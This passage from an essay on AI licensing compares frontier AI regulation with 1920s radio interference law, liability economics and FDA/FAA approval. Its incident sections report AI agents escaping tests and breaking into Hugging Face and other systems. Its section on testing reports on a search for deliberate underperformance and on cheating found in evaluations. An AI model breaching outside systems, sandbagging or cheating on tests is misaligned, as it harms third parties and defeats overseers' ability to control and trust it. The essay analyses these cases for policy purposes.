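Racing matters more if one careless developer can undo everyone else's care. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a low, circular island where each landowner builds the dike along his own coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point. If nine of ten owners build to ten feet and the tenth builds to four, a five-foot flood covers the whole island, and raising the other nine stretches to twelve feet would not help. Hirshleifer contrasted this with goods for which only the best effort counts, such as shooting down an incoming missile, where one hit is enough.

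With some AI risks, as with a dike, protection depends on the weakest part. If any one of several models could help somebody start a pandemic, a criminal will look for the one with the worst safeguards, and the others' precautions matter much less. But the best effort counts when companies use models to look for software flaws, because everyone benefits if one company's model finds a flaw first and reports it.

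Hirshleifer's analysis is more hopeful than the island example suggests. An owner who skimps floods his own fields along with his neighbours', so each has good reason to match the others, and people contribute more willingly than they do to most public goods. AI developers would have the same reason if they believed that they would share in any catastrophe and had nothing to gain by finishing first. A prize for finishing a stretch of dike first would change the owners' behaviour, and developers in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model compete for such a prize. The prize also explains why voluntary agreements are fragile. They work best among companies that already want to be careful, but a dike protects the island only if reluctant owners maintain their stretches too. Amodei acknowledged this in a passage of his September essay that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*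 quotes, writing that regulating every American frontier company was the most effective method because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate.

### A licence or a common speed limit

Racing could justify at least three kinds of rule: a cap on the number of developers, a minimum safety standard, or a limit on pace. In the first version of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, with μ and e both equal to 1, a cap that reduced four teams to two would lower the chance of disaster from 75 to 50 per cent, but the two would still be racing. If the law instead made every team choose a safety level of 0.9, the chance would be 10 per cent however many teams there were. The most able team would still win, because all of them would have given up the same amount of speed. In this model, a standard therefore works better than a cap whenever officials can measure safety and enforce the rule.

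That condition is demanding, as the people who proposed AI licences in 2023 conceded when they described the tests as immature. A limit on pace is easier for officials to apply, because counting days is easier than judging a model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the version that Amodei proposed in November. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the model for security and safety research. The weakness of any such rule is that it can't ensure a company uses the time carefully, since the company could spend the 60 days planning its next training run.

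A speed limit of this sort is not a licence, because drivers can obey it without asking permission and all of them can obey it at once. Racing differs most from interference in how it responds to such a uniform limit. A rule that slows all developers equally can reduce the damage from racing, because each hurries for fear of falling behind the others. If the Federal Radio Commission had halved the power of every station on a shared channel, listeners between them would have heard the same muddle, since only the ratio of signal strengths mattered.

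Parts of Amodei's proposal nonetheless come closer to licensing. The responsible agency could extend the waiting period. Authorities could stop a company from releasing a model, or from training or using it internally, if independent tests found an unacceptable risk, and they could block models above a given capability that lacked matching safeguards. These powers would stop a developer that had already gone ahead, so they fall short of requiring permission. But if the agency could extend the wait for as long as it liked, a company would in effect need a licence, because it could not proceed until an official was satisfied.

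Racing justifies some form of compulsion, and a private agreement among the companies would not be a good substitute. Competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, and Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a race for market share is dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A statute that sets the pace for everyone meets both objections better, because the companies would not decide when their rivals may proceed.

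It would not bind developers abroad, however, who are also in the race. President Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins with AI wins", TheWrap reported. Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to *AI*, Parekh's (2026) newsletter post about the November essay. If each 90-day wait delayed the next American model by the full 90 days, and Chinese developers kept up their pace, two waits would use up a six-month lead. The actual delay would probably be shorter, since companies can do other work while they wait. But a government that expected the full delay would have the same reason to shorten the wait that a company has to shorten its tests.

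## Seeing the harm and tracing its source

Any rule for AI developers, whether a safety standard or a limit on pace, depends on officials being able to tell when a developer is putting people at risk. This was the easy part of radio policy in 1926, because listeners heard the interference at home and engineers could work out which station was responsible. With AI, both the harm and its source are harder to identify, although judging interference has also proved less simple than it looked in the 1920s.

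### Finding the station

People harmed by radio interference heard it immediately, on a device they already owned. It also happened often enough for anyone to tell a bad station from a tolerable one. Suppose one station spoils reception on three evenings in ten and another on three in a hundred. The chance of ten clear evenings in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, near the first station and 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 per cent, near the second. A fortnight of listening would usually show which station was worse.

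The whistle did not show which station had strayed from its frequency, but stations announced their call letters on the air, and an inspector could find the one at fault by measuring each station's frequency against a known standard.

If a transmitter did not identify itself, engineers could find it by direction finding. A loop antenna, which is a coil of wire on a frame, picks up the most signal when its edge points at the transmitter and almost none when its flat side does. An operator turns the loop until the signal fades, then draws a line on a map in the direction the flat side faces. A second operator does the same from somewhere else, and the transmitter is where the lines cross. For example, if the operators are ten miles apart on an east-west road, and the western one gets a bearing to the north-east and the eastern one to the north-west, the transmitter is five miles north of the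 midpoint between them. At a distance of 20 miles, an error of two degrees puts the line off by about 0.7 miles, so the operators drive closer and repeat the measurement.

Radio interference can be traced because a station can't interfere without transmitting, and the signal that does the harm leads back to the station. The nearest equivalent in AI is the computing power that a large training run uses. It is hard to hide, but it shows only that somebody is training a model, not whether the model is dangerous.

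### How much interference is harmful

Radio regulators worked for decades without saying how much interference was too much. Tenhula and Frank found that the international radio regulations of 1938 used the word "interference" more than 75 times and never defined it. Governments first defined "harmful interference" in the regulations they agreed at Atlantic City in 1947, and the FCC copied the definition into its rules in December 1948. Conferences revised the wording in 1959 and 1979. Under the present version, interference is harmful if it endangers a radionavigation service or another safety service, or if it "seriously degrades, obstructs, or repeatedly interrupts" any other radio service that is following the rules.

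The definition contains no number. It also protects some users more than others, as CommLawBlog's *Finding the harm in harmful interference* (2009) explained. The FCC's rules protect a band's "primary" users against everyone else. "Secondary" users have to accept interference from primary users, and unlicensed users have to accept it from everybody. The same stray signal can therefore break the rules if it disrupts a licensed service but not if it disrupts a home Wi-Fi router.

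In 2014 the FCC's Technological Advisory Council wrote that deciding whether interference is harmful was "technically complex and highly subjective". Critics blame the vague definition for delays to new wireless services, while its defenders value the flexibility. They disagree about marginal cases. The stations that moved onto one another's frequencies in 1926 caused interference that was harmful by any plausible definition, so the Federal Radio Commission could act against them without one. An AI regulator could also manage with a vague standard if it had plenty of obvious cases to start from.

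The FCC now often has to judge interference before it happens. The traditional method is worst-case analysis, which assumes that every transmitter is running at full power in the worst possible place at the same time. The alternative, probabilistic analysis, estimates how likely each of those conditions is. Westling and Stout (2026), in *The AI Boom Still Runs on Old-Fashioned Airwaves*, report that the FCC used probabilistic analysis when it opened the 6 GHz band, which Wi-Fi now uses, and that a federal appeals court upheld it. They want the FCC to make the method its default.

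Suppose a Wi-Fi device can disturb an existing radio link only if it is outdoors, in the path of the beam, on the same channel and at full power. If each condition holds one time in ten, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold is one in 10,000. A worst-case analysis would assume that all four hold. But with 100,000 such devices in the area, about ten would cause interference at any moment, and more would if the conditions tended to occur together.

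When radio officials act on a calculated risk rather than a complaint, they come closest to doing what an AI regulator would have to do. But the FCC can check its calculations. If engineers predict that ten devices will cause trouble and the operators of the link report a hundred, the prediction was wrong and the FCC can tighten the rule. Nobody can check a forecast of an AI catastrophe this way, because the first useful observation would be the catastrophe itself.

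### Ten quiet years

Suppose the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is either 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The difference matters a great deal for policy, since the chance of at least one catastrophe over a century is 63 per cent at the higher figure and about 10 per cent at the lower. Ten years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for the lower figure, because the chance of such a decade is about 90 per cent at the higher figure and 99 per cent at the lower.

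At 1 per cent a year, the chance of ten quiet years is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904. At 0.1 per cent, it is 0.999¹⁰, or 0.990. A quiet decade was very likely either way, so it is weak evidence for choosing between the two figures. Someone who first thought them equally plausible should now give the lower one a 0.990/(0.990 + 0.904), or 52 per cent, chance of being right. It would take about 330 quiet years to make the record 20 times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one. Ten evenings of listening gave stronger evidence about the two radio stations because the harm was common.

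A quiet decade does count against very high estimates. If the yearly risk were 30 per cent, the chance of ten quiet years would be under 3 per cent, and ten quiet years would rule out any constant risk above about 26 per cent a year by the usual statistical standard. Some forecasts are alarming enough that experience could discredit them fairly soon. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said in late 2026 that there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) called the prospect of an overthrow that soon an outlier even among people who worry about extreme risks, most of whom expect such dangers in a few years.

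These are judgements by well-informed people, and no observed frequency can settle which of them is right. Insurers can price house fires because thousands happen every year. The risk from AI is harder to estimate than the calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. Developers replace their best models every few months, so ten quiet years would mostly be evidence about models that nobody uses any more.

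### The incidents of 2026

Smaller failures have happened, and they might make up for the missing record of large ones. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, suspecting an AI agent but not knowing whose. OpenAI contacted the company about the news within a day, still unaware that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). It contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July about its findings, and only then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public the next day.

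Other cases took much longer to come out. AI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. The earliest breach was in April, so the public learned of it at least three months later.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it had a security team watching its systems, but it needed the developer's help to trace the source. KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* reported that Hugging Face learned who was responsible only in the week after it announced the attack. In radio terms, the listener heard the whistle, but only the station could identify where it came from. Had the agents been running on an open-weight model downloaded by an anonymous person, there might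 have been no company with both records to check and a reason to come forward.

The developer did not find everything at once either. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its review was turning up a small number of further cases, including four accounts on four outside services that its models had accessed during the same incident and a few more in other tests. It said it had found nothing else as severe. CyberScoop, citing OpenAI's August technical report, reported that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. Outsiders had no way to see this warning sign.

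People also disagree about what it means to trace an attack to an AI system. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told KTVU that talk of rogue AI takes pressure off the company, since "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University thought that the agents had carried out the hack by themselves, as far as anyone could tell. Both can be right, and a licensing agency would not have to choose between them, because its licence would bind the company that ran the test whether the company had been careless or had not expected the attack.

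The incidents make one kind of AI harm observable, in which a system escapes a test and damages somebody else's computers. Victims can detect this, and investigators can usually reconstruct it if the developer cooperates. This is a real change from 2023, when the argument for licensing rested almost entirely on prediction. The incidents provide much less evidence about the catastrophes the licence is supposed to prevent, and none about whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

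Even for loss of control, investigators can count escapes but cannot directly observe how likely each one is to become a catastrophe. Suppose there are four serious escapes a year. If each has a one in 400 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 1 per cent. If the chance is one in 4,000, the risk is about 0.1 per cent. A regulator should still want to know the count, because more escapes are worse than fewer, but cannot use it to tell these two cases apart. Investigators can learn something about the chance of catastrophe by asking how each escape ended. The agents at Hugging Face stopped partly because a victim noticed them, which is less reassuring than if their developer had shut them down.

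### Tests instead of experience

Officials can't wait for catastrophes to learn which models are dangerous, so they would have to rely on evaluations. An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do when left alone, or whether users can get past its safeguards. For example, researchers might give an agent a practice network to break into and record how far it gets. Aircraft certification and drug trials also use tests rather than waiting for accidents. For licensing, the important question is whether a model that passes is safe.

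Repeating a test is much faster than waiting a year, but it can still miss rare behaviour. If a model does nothing dangerous in 300 runs, the rate of dangerous behaviour in those conditions is probably below 1 per cent. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs would have a 97 per cent chance of not appearing in the test, but would occur about a hundred times in a million uses.

Tests of ability are similarly lopsided. A model that breaks into the practice network has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. To grant a licence, officials would need evidence that a model cannot do something, which is harder for a test to establish.

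The best-known measure of general ability comes from METR, a nonprofit research group. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, where length is how long a human expert takes. METR has models attempt more than a hundred software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results to find the time horizon.

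The method needs some tasks that the model usually fails. If a model completes 95 per cent of one-hour tasks, 80 per cent of four-hour tasks and 65 per cent of the longest ones available, at 16 hours, its success rate never falls to half. The horizon then lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on how the researchers extend the curve. This is roughly what happened in 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In March, METR acknowledged in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that the results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved more of the tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed those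 for older models less.

By May, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June it cautioned that its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. The measure had stopped giving an upper limit just as models became capable enough for regulators to want one. A field engineer can usually switch to a less sensitive range when a radio signal exceeds the meter's scale, but METR had to create longer tasks and pay people to do them.

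It published the results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were also "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, still came closer than those of a year earlier, which had been "clearly below the bar".

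Open-ended work is hard to score because people disagree about what a good result is, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Tests that are easy to score may therefore exaggerate what models can do elsewhere. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared forecasts based on METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. He found that models managed much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts implied. He also found that the length of real work task OpenAI's models could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than forecast between June and October.

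Naam's criticism is a good reason to distrust predictions of imminent superintelligence, but it is less reassuring about hacking. Models do best on tasks with a clear result that a program can check, and breaking into a computer is one of them. In July, agents' actions went beyond a practice network. Biological risk is harder to test, because evaluators cannot let someone try to start a pandemic with a model's help. They have to use substitutes, such as exam questions or harmless laboratory work, and guess how far the results apply to a real attempt.

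A model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently from how it would in ordinary use. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a search for signs that OpenAI's GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. Researchers had an AI system review the model's reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. The review also caught many cases of cheating. The researchers' confidence rested in part on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, and they expected to need considerable further work as models improved.

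### Who gets to see the evidence

The Federal Radio Commission could listen to a station without its permission. AI evaluators can test a released model from outside, but they depend on the developer for access to unreleased models, training data and internal records, where the earliest signs of trouble are likely to be.

METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 was unusually thorough for an outside assessment. Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it judged that its models had not reached this threshold, and it invited METR to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. As 80,000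 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains, they attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

An official deciding whether Anthropic had crossed that threshold would find the estimate compatible with either answer. Readers outside the company are in an even weaker position. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. The researchers could publish their main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material, but everyone else has to trust their judgement.

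Mother Jones contrasted this arrangement with bank supervision, where examiners are independent of the banks they inspect. Anthropic has promised six METR staff the kind of access its employees have, but that too is a policy the company can change. A licensing law could make access a condition of operating. Officials could then read confidential evidence without publishing it, which would answer Anthropic's objection about competitors, and the agency could compare several developers' records. The evidence would still be hard to interpret. METR's researchers wrote that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible reading, and that both they and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure what to make of it.

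## Permission before or remedy after

A government as unsure of the evidence as METR's researchers were can act after a developer causes harm, or it can make every developer ask permission first. American radio went through both arrangements within a year. From July 1926 to February 1927, a station that suffered interference had no regulator to turn to and could only sue, as one station in Chicago did.

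### The Tribune's wavelength

The Chicago Tribune newspaper owned a radio station, WGN, which had more than 500,000 listeners, most of them in the city. In December 1925 the station began broadcasting on 302.8 metres, or about 990 kHz, and no other station in Illinois was close enough to interfere with it. In September 1926, two months after Hoover gave up regulating, a rival moved onto that wavelength or very near it. Moultry's summary of the case, *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*, names the rival's operators as a local broadcasting company, an electrical school and a Chicago resident called Guyon. The Tribune obtained a temporary order against them from a state court in Cook County, and they asked the court to lift it.

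The Tribune claimed a right to the wavelength because it had used it for a long time, spent a lot of money on the station and built up an audience that associated the wavelength with it. The rivals replied that nobody could privately control a wavelength, and that they were 40 kilocycles (four channels) away and caused no interference. But many receivers of the time could not separate two strong local stations so close together.

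The court sided with the Tribune in November. Hazlett (1998), in *Oak Leaves and the Origins of the 1927 Radio Act*, says the court awarded the frequency on the homesteading principle, under which whoever first occupies and works unclaimed land becomes its owner. Radio Broadcast (1927) called the decision "a most acceptable precedent", although it came from a court of limited jurisdiction. By then the New York station WHN had hired a former mayor, John F. Hylan, to sue its neighbour WRNY for putting a steady whistle on WHN's programmes, and the magazine predicted many more suits.

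A court order suits this kind of harm. Once the rival retuned its transmitter, the Tribune's listeners could hear their programmes again, and two months of whistling had done no lasting damage. The rival's wealth did not matter, because the court ordered it to change frequency rather than pay damages.

Each court order bound only the parties to the case, so a station that had to leave 990 kHz would go somewhere else on the dial and might spoil another station's signal. By early 1927 there were about eight stations for every wavelength, and judges in different states would have had to settle their disputes one at a time. A single office with a list of all the stations could do this far better. Each conflict was minor and easy to reverse, so the best argument for replacing lawsuits with licences was the number of conflicts.

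Economists disagree about whether the ruling pushed Congress to act. Hazlett argued in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* that the court had established private property rights in spectrum, and in his 1998 article that Congress passed the Radio Act to prevent such rights. Twight, in *What congressmen knew and when they knew it*, objects that this account gets the order of events in Congress wrong. The dates support her objection, because both houses had passed radio bills by July 1926, four months before the ruling. But Congress made every applicant sign away any claim based on earlier use, the kind of claim the Tribune had won.

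### Who knows, who can pay and who will sue

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) asked when society should rely on liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause, and when it should regulate them in advance. He named four things that matter: whether authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. He thought it broadly sensible that, in practice, courts deal with most ordinary accidents while governments directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment.

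Regulation suited radio partly because a central office could find out which frequencies were free across the region, which someone with a new transmitter in 1926 could not easily do. *The Law of Radio Communication* (Davis, 1927) describes people who learned only after building their stations that there was no channel for them. The 1927 Act therefore required a construction permit before building began, as other laws already did for dams.

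With frontier AI, by contrast, developers mostly know more than officials, because developers train the models, run the tests and hold the records. Officials learn most of what they know from them. On Shavell's reasoning, that is a reason to let developers choose their own precautions and make them pay for the harm when those precautions fail. But governments know more than companies about some things, such as secret research on biological weapons. A developer can also know more than any official and still not know enough, as when OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in the attack on Hugging Face.

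Ability to pay matters because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Shavell (2005) analysed judgment-proof people, whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. They take too little care and engage in the risky activity too often.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a developer spends x on safety and the chance of a catastrophe is a/x, so that doubling the spending halves the risk. The catastrophe would cost society C. The best amount to spend minimises the total of safety spending and expected harm,

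x + aC/x,

which happens at x = √(aC). A developer with assets y that cares only about money minimises x + ay/x instead, because y is the most a court can take from it, and so it spends only √(ay).

If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a is $100,000, the developer should spend $1 billion on safety, which gives a risk of one in 10,000. With assets of $100 billion, 1 per cent of the possible harm, it would spend only $100 million, and the risk would be ten times higher, at one in 1,000. These figures are invented, and real developers have reasons besides lawsuits to avoid a catastrophe, which might kill their own staff. But the conclusion that liability gives too weak an incentive when the harm exceeds the company's assets does not depend on the numbers.

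The problem arises only when a company causes more harm than it can pay for. That hardly ever happens with a radio station, and it does not happen with AI accidents of the sort seen in 2026, because a large developer can afford to compensate a company whose computers its agents broke into.

Shavell's 2005 article considered two remedies, minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance. Insurance can restore the incentive to be careful if the insurer can check precautions and charge careless customers more. If it can't check, a fully insured customer has little reason to take care. Insurance also helps only up to the amount the insurer can pay, and no insurer could pay $10 trillion. Both remedies are a mild form of prior permission, because a company that lacks the assets or the policy is not allowed to operate.

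The two cases also differ in whether victims would sue. In 1926 an individual listener lost only an evening's entertainment, which was not worth a lawyer's fee, but the Tribune had lost part of its audience, could afford to go to court and knew whom to sue. Hugging Face would be in a similar position once it knew whose agents had attacked it. Victims of a pandemic would have to prove that a model had helped somebody start it and that the person would have failed without that help. The evidence would be in the developer's logs, but there would be none if the model had run on a private computer. The victims might also be dead, and after a bad enough catastrophe there might be no working courts.

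Cost is an argument for liability. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, pointed out that a regulator checks people whether or not they have done harm, while courts examine only those who have. Suppose ten developers each have a one in 1,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and a thorough examination of one developer costs $20 million. Examining all ten every year would cost a regulator $200 million annually, while courts would examine one case a century on average.

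That is a very good reason to wait for the accident with broken pavements or faulty toasters, but a poor one when the accident costs $10 trillion. In the example above, an examination that made the developer spend the full $1 billion would reduce the expected harm from $10 billion to $1 billion. A $20 million fee is trivial by comparison, provided the examination works.

In terms of knowledge and cost, the case for requiring permission in advance was stronger for radio than it is for AI. The government could learn things that radio applicants did not know, and a commission could settle hundreds of conflicts more cheaply than judges could. The case is much stronger for AI when a catastrophe would be too large for the developer to pay for or would leave nobody able to sue. This argument does not cover the many AI harms that a developer could pay for.

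### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a way to make liability work even for harms too large for anyone to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should hold developers of dangerous systems strictly liable, meaning they pay for harm even if they were not careless. He would also require insurance. His most distinctive idea is to award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse, so that companies pay for the risk of catastrophe while they still exist and someone is there to sue them.

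If one in k accidents of a certain kind would become a catastrophe costing C, the extra payment for each accident should be C/k. Over many accidents, the payments add up to the expected cost of the catastrophes. For example, if one in 400 escapes by AI agents like the one in July 2026 would become a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the payment for each escape should be $25 billion. If one in 4,000 would, it should be $2.5 billion.

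This scheme is attractive because no official has to define a safe model. Developers would use what they know about their own systems to avoid large payments, and would have a reason to go beyond any minimum standard. The scheme would also make use of past incidents.

But the court would have to estimate k, which an investigator cannot observe by counting escapes. A licensing agency would have the same problem. Mistakes about damages are easier to tolerate than mistakes about licensing, because a payment ten times too small would still make a developer more careful than no payment would, whereas a licence is either granted or refused.

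The scheme also relies on smaller accidents happening first. That is plausible for agents that escape from tests, since several already have. It is less plausible for a model that helps one person make a biological weapon, because the first sign might be the outbreak itself. American law is another obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the actual loss would be constitutional. If a break-in caused $100 million of damage, a $25 billion payment would be 250 times the loss.

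Liability could still supplement licensing. A developer that met an agency's minimum standard but remained liable for accidents would have a reason to deal with dangers the agency missed. Drug companies are in roughly this position, since patients can often sue over a medicine that the FDA approved.

### Approval before anyone agrees what is safe

Drug licensing in the United States began after a disaster that a simple test would have prevented. In 1937 S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance but had not tested whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, which is used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died before the FDA had retrieved the remaining 234 gallons. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

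Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, uses this story to argue that AI is now where medicine was just before the disaster. The comparison suggests that prior permission works best when good tests exist but companies skip them. Toxicity tests existed in 1937 and the company had skipped them, so a law requiring them was bound to help. AI companies already run many tests, but for some of the worst dangers nobody knows which test would show whether a model is safe. Requiring permission does not by itself produce such a test, although it gives a company that wants to sell its model a strong reason to look for one that will satisfy the regulator.

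Salvador describes in detail a possible approval process based on the FAA's certification of aircraft. It would apply to any model that a developer plans to train with more than a certain amount of computing power.

1. Before training, the developer applies for authorisation. It gives a timetable, an estimate of how the model's abilities will grow, and proof that it has the agreed safety and security measures in place.
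2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements that the model must meet, and the developer plans an experiment for each. One requirement might be that a novice cannot get working instructions for a biological weapon from the model.
3. After training, the developer performs the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that states how the developer may release it and what safety measures must continue afterwards.

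Requiring permission before training resembles the construction permit of 1927, but the reasons differ. The radio permit mainly saved applicants from wasting money on a station that could never get a channel. Davis noted that the law did not forbid building without a permit. It only denied the owner an operating licence afterwards, which avoided any doubt about federal authority. Denying the licence was enough because a station that may not transmit is useless, whereas an unlicensed model can still be used inside the company or by a thief. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so a licence that covered only release would not have applied to them.

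Salvador presents aviation as proof that approval can succeed, citing two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure leaves out the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft, relying heavily on Boeing's own engineers. Certification failed there where the regulator depended most on the company's knowledge. Aircraft certifiers also have a century of crashes to learn from.

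Salvador says an approval scheme still faces major difficulties, including writing a complete list of requirements, designing reliable experiments for each one, stopping companies from using unapproved models internally, and finding a better way than computing power to identify dangerous models. His most urgent recommendations are to improve the tests, decide what a model must show before release, and track computing power better, all of which a scheme needs before it can work.

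Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024) they define approval regulation as requiring a minimum of experiments before the government grants a licence, and argue that frontier AI fits this model badly in several ways. A drug is a fixed chemical for a particular disease, whereas an AI model has no fixed purpose, and other companies may alter it or connect it to new tools after release. Different parties train the model, adapt it and use it, so it isn't obvious who should apply for the licence. The harm may spread to people who never used the product. Above all, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, a condition that economists call Knightian uncertainty. Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests first, without ruling out approval.

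Suppose that releasing a model would bring $20 billion of benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Refusing permission is better if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2 per cent, because 0.2 per cent of $10 trillion is $20 billion. If officials know only that the chance is between 0.01 and 1 per cent, they cannot tell whether to refuse. Whichever side has to prove its case then loses, as the workplace safety agency did over benzene.

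A licence requirement therefore leaves safety uncertain and makes the developer bear the consequences, including the loss of a model that may have been safe. That is reasonable when a wrong approval would be irreversible and a wrong refusal would waste only money or time. It is less reasonable if the agency refuses everything out of caution, because the public then loses medicines, scientific results and better software without learning whether the risk was real. A refusal is most useful if the agency tells the developer which experiment would change its decision.

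### When the state may step in

The proposals and laws of 2026 differ mainly in how early they let the state act. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would let it act earliest. The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency is running and has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It would ban outright any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban includes systems that somebody could easily modify to have such abilities, so the agency would have to assess a model's potential abilities as well as its current ones. A company that broke the rules would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

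The bill would screen ordinary models, but nobody could get permission for superintelligence. The Federal Radio Commission let existing stations keep broadcasting while it worked out a plan. It could take that risk because a mistake meant a few more weeks of whistling interference. Sanders and Casar would instead make developers stop until the rules exist, which makes sense if the harm they fear is irreversible and near enough to happen before then.

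Anthropic has promoted a much later trigger for government intervention. Reuters, citing Politico, reported on 16 October 2026 that the company had shown members of Congress a draft bill under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would periodically assess the companies and their models and report any such risk to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Only Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

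This approach is closer to the Tribune's lawsuit than to the Radio Act. A judge hears evidence about one model and one danger, while other developers carry on. The government is the plaintiff and can sue before any harm has occurred. The advantages are that officials would not have to define safety in general and could not easily shut down a company for political reasons.

The rule's weak point is its requirement that a risk be imminent. The threshold sets a size for the harm, but the worst AI risks are improbable as well as large. If a judge took "imminent" to mean more likely than not, a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe would stay in use, even though its expected harm is $100 billion. In the example of the $20 billion model, the judge would require a probability 250 times as high as the one at which refusal becomes worthwhile. The timing is also loose,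 because the 72 hours start only when an assessment ends. The attack on Hugging Face was over within three days, before anyone outside OpenAI could have assessed the agents. Anthropic, like any developer, would also gain from a rule that keeps its models on sale until somebody proves them dangerous.

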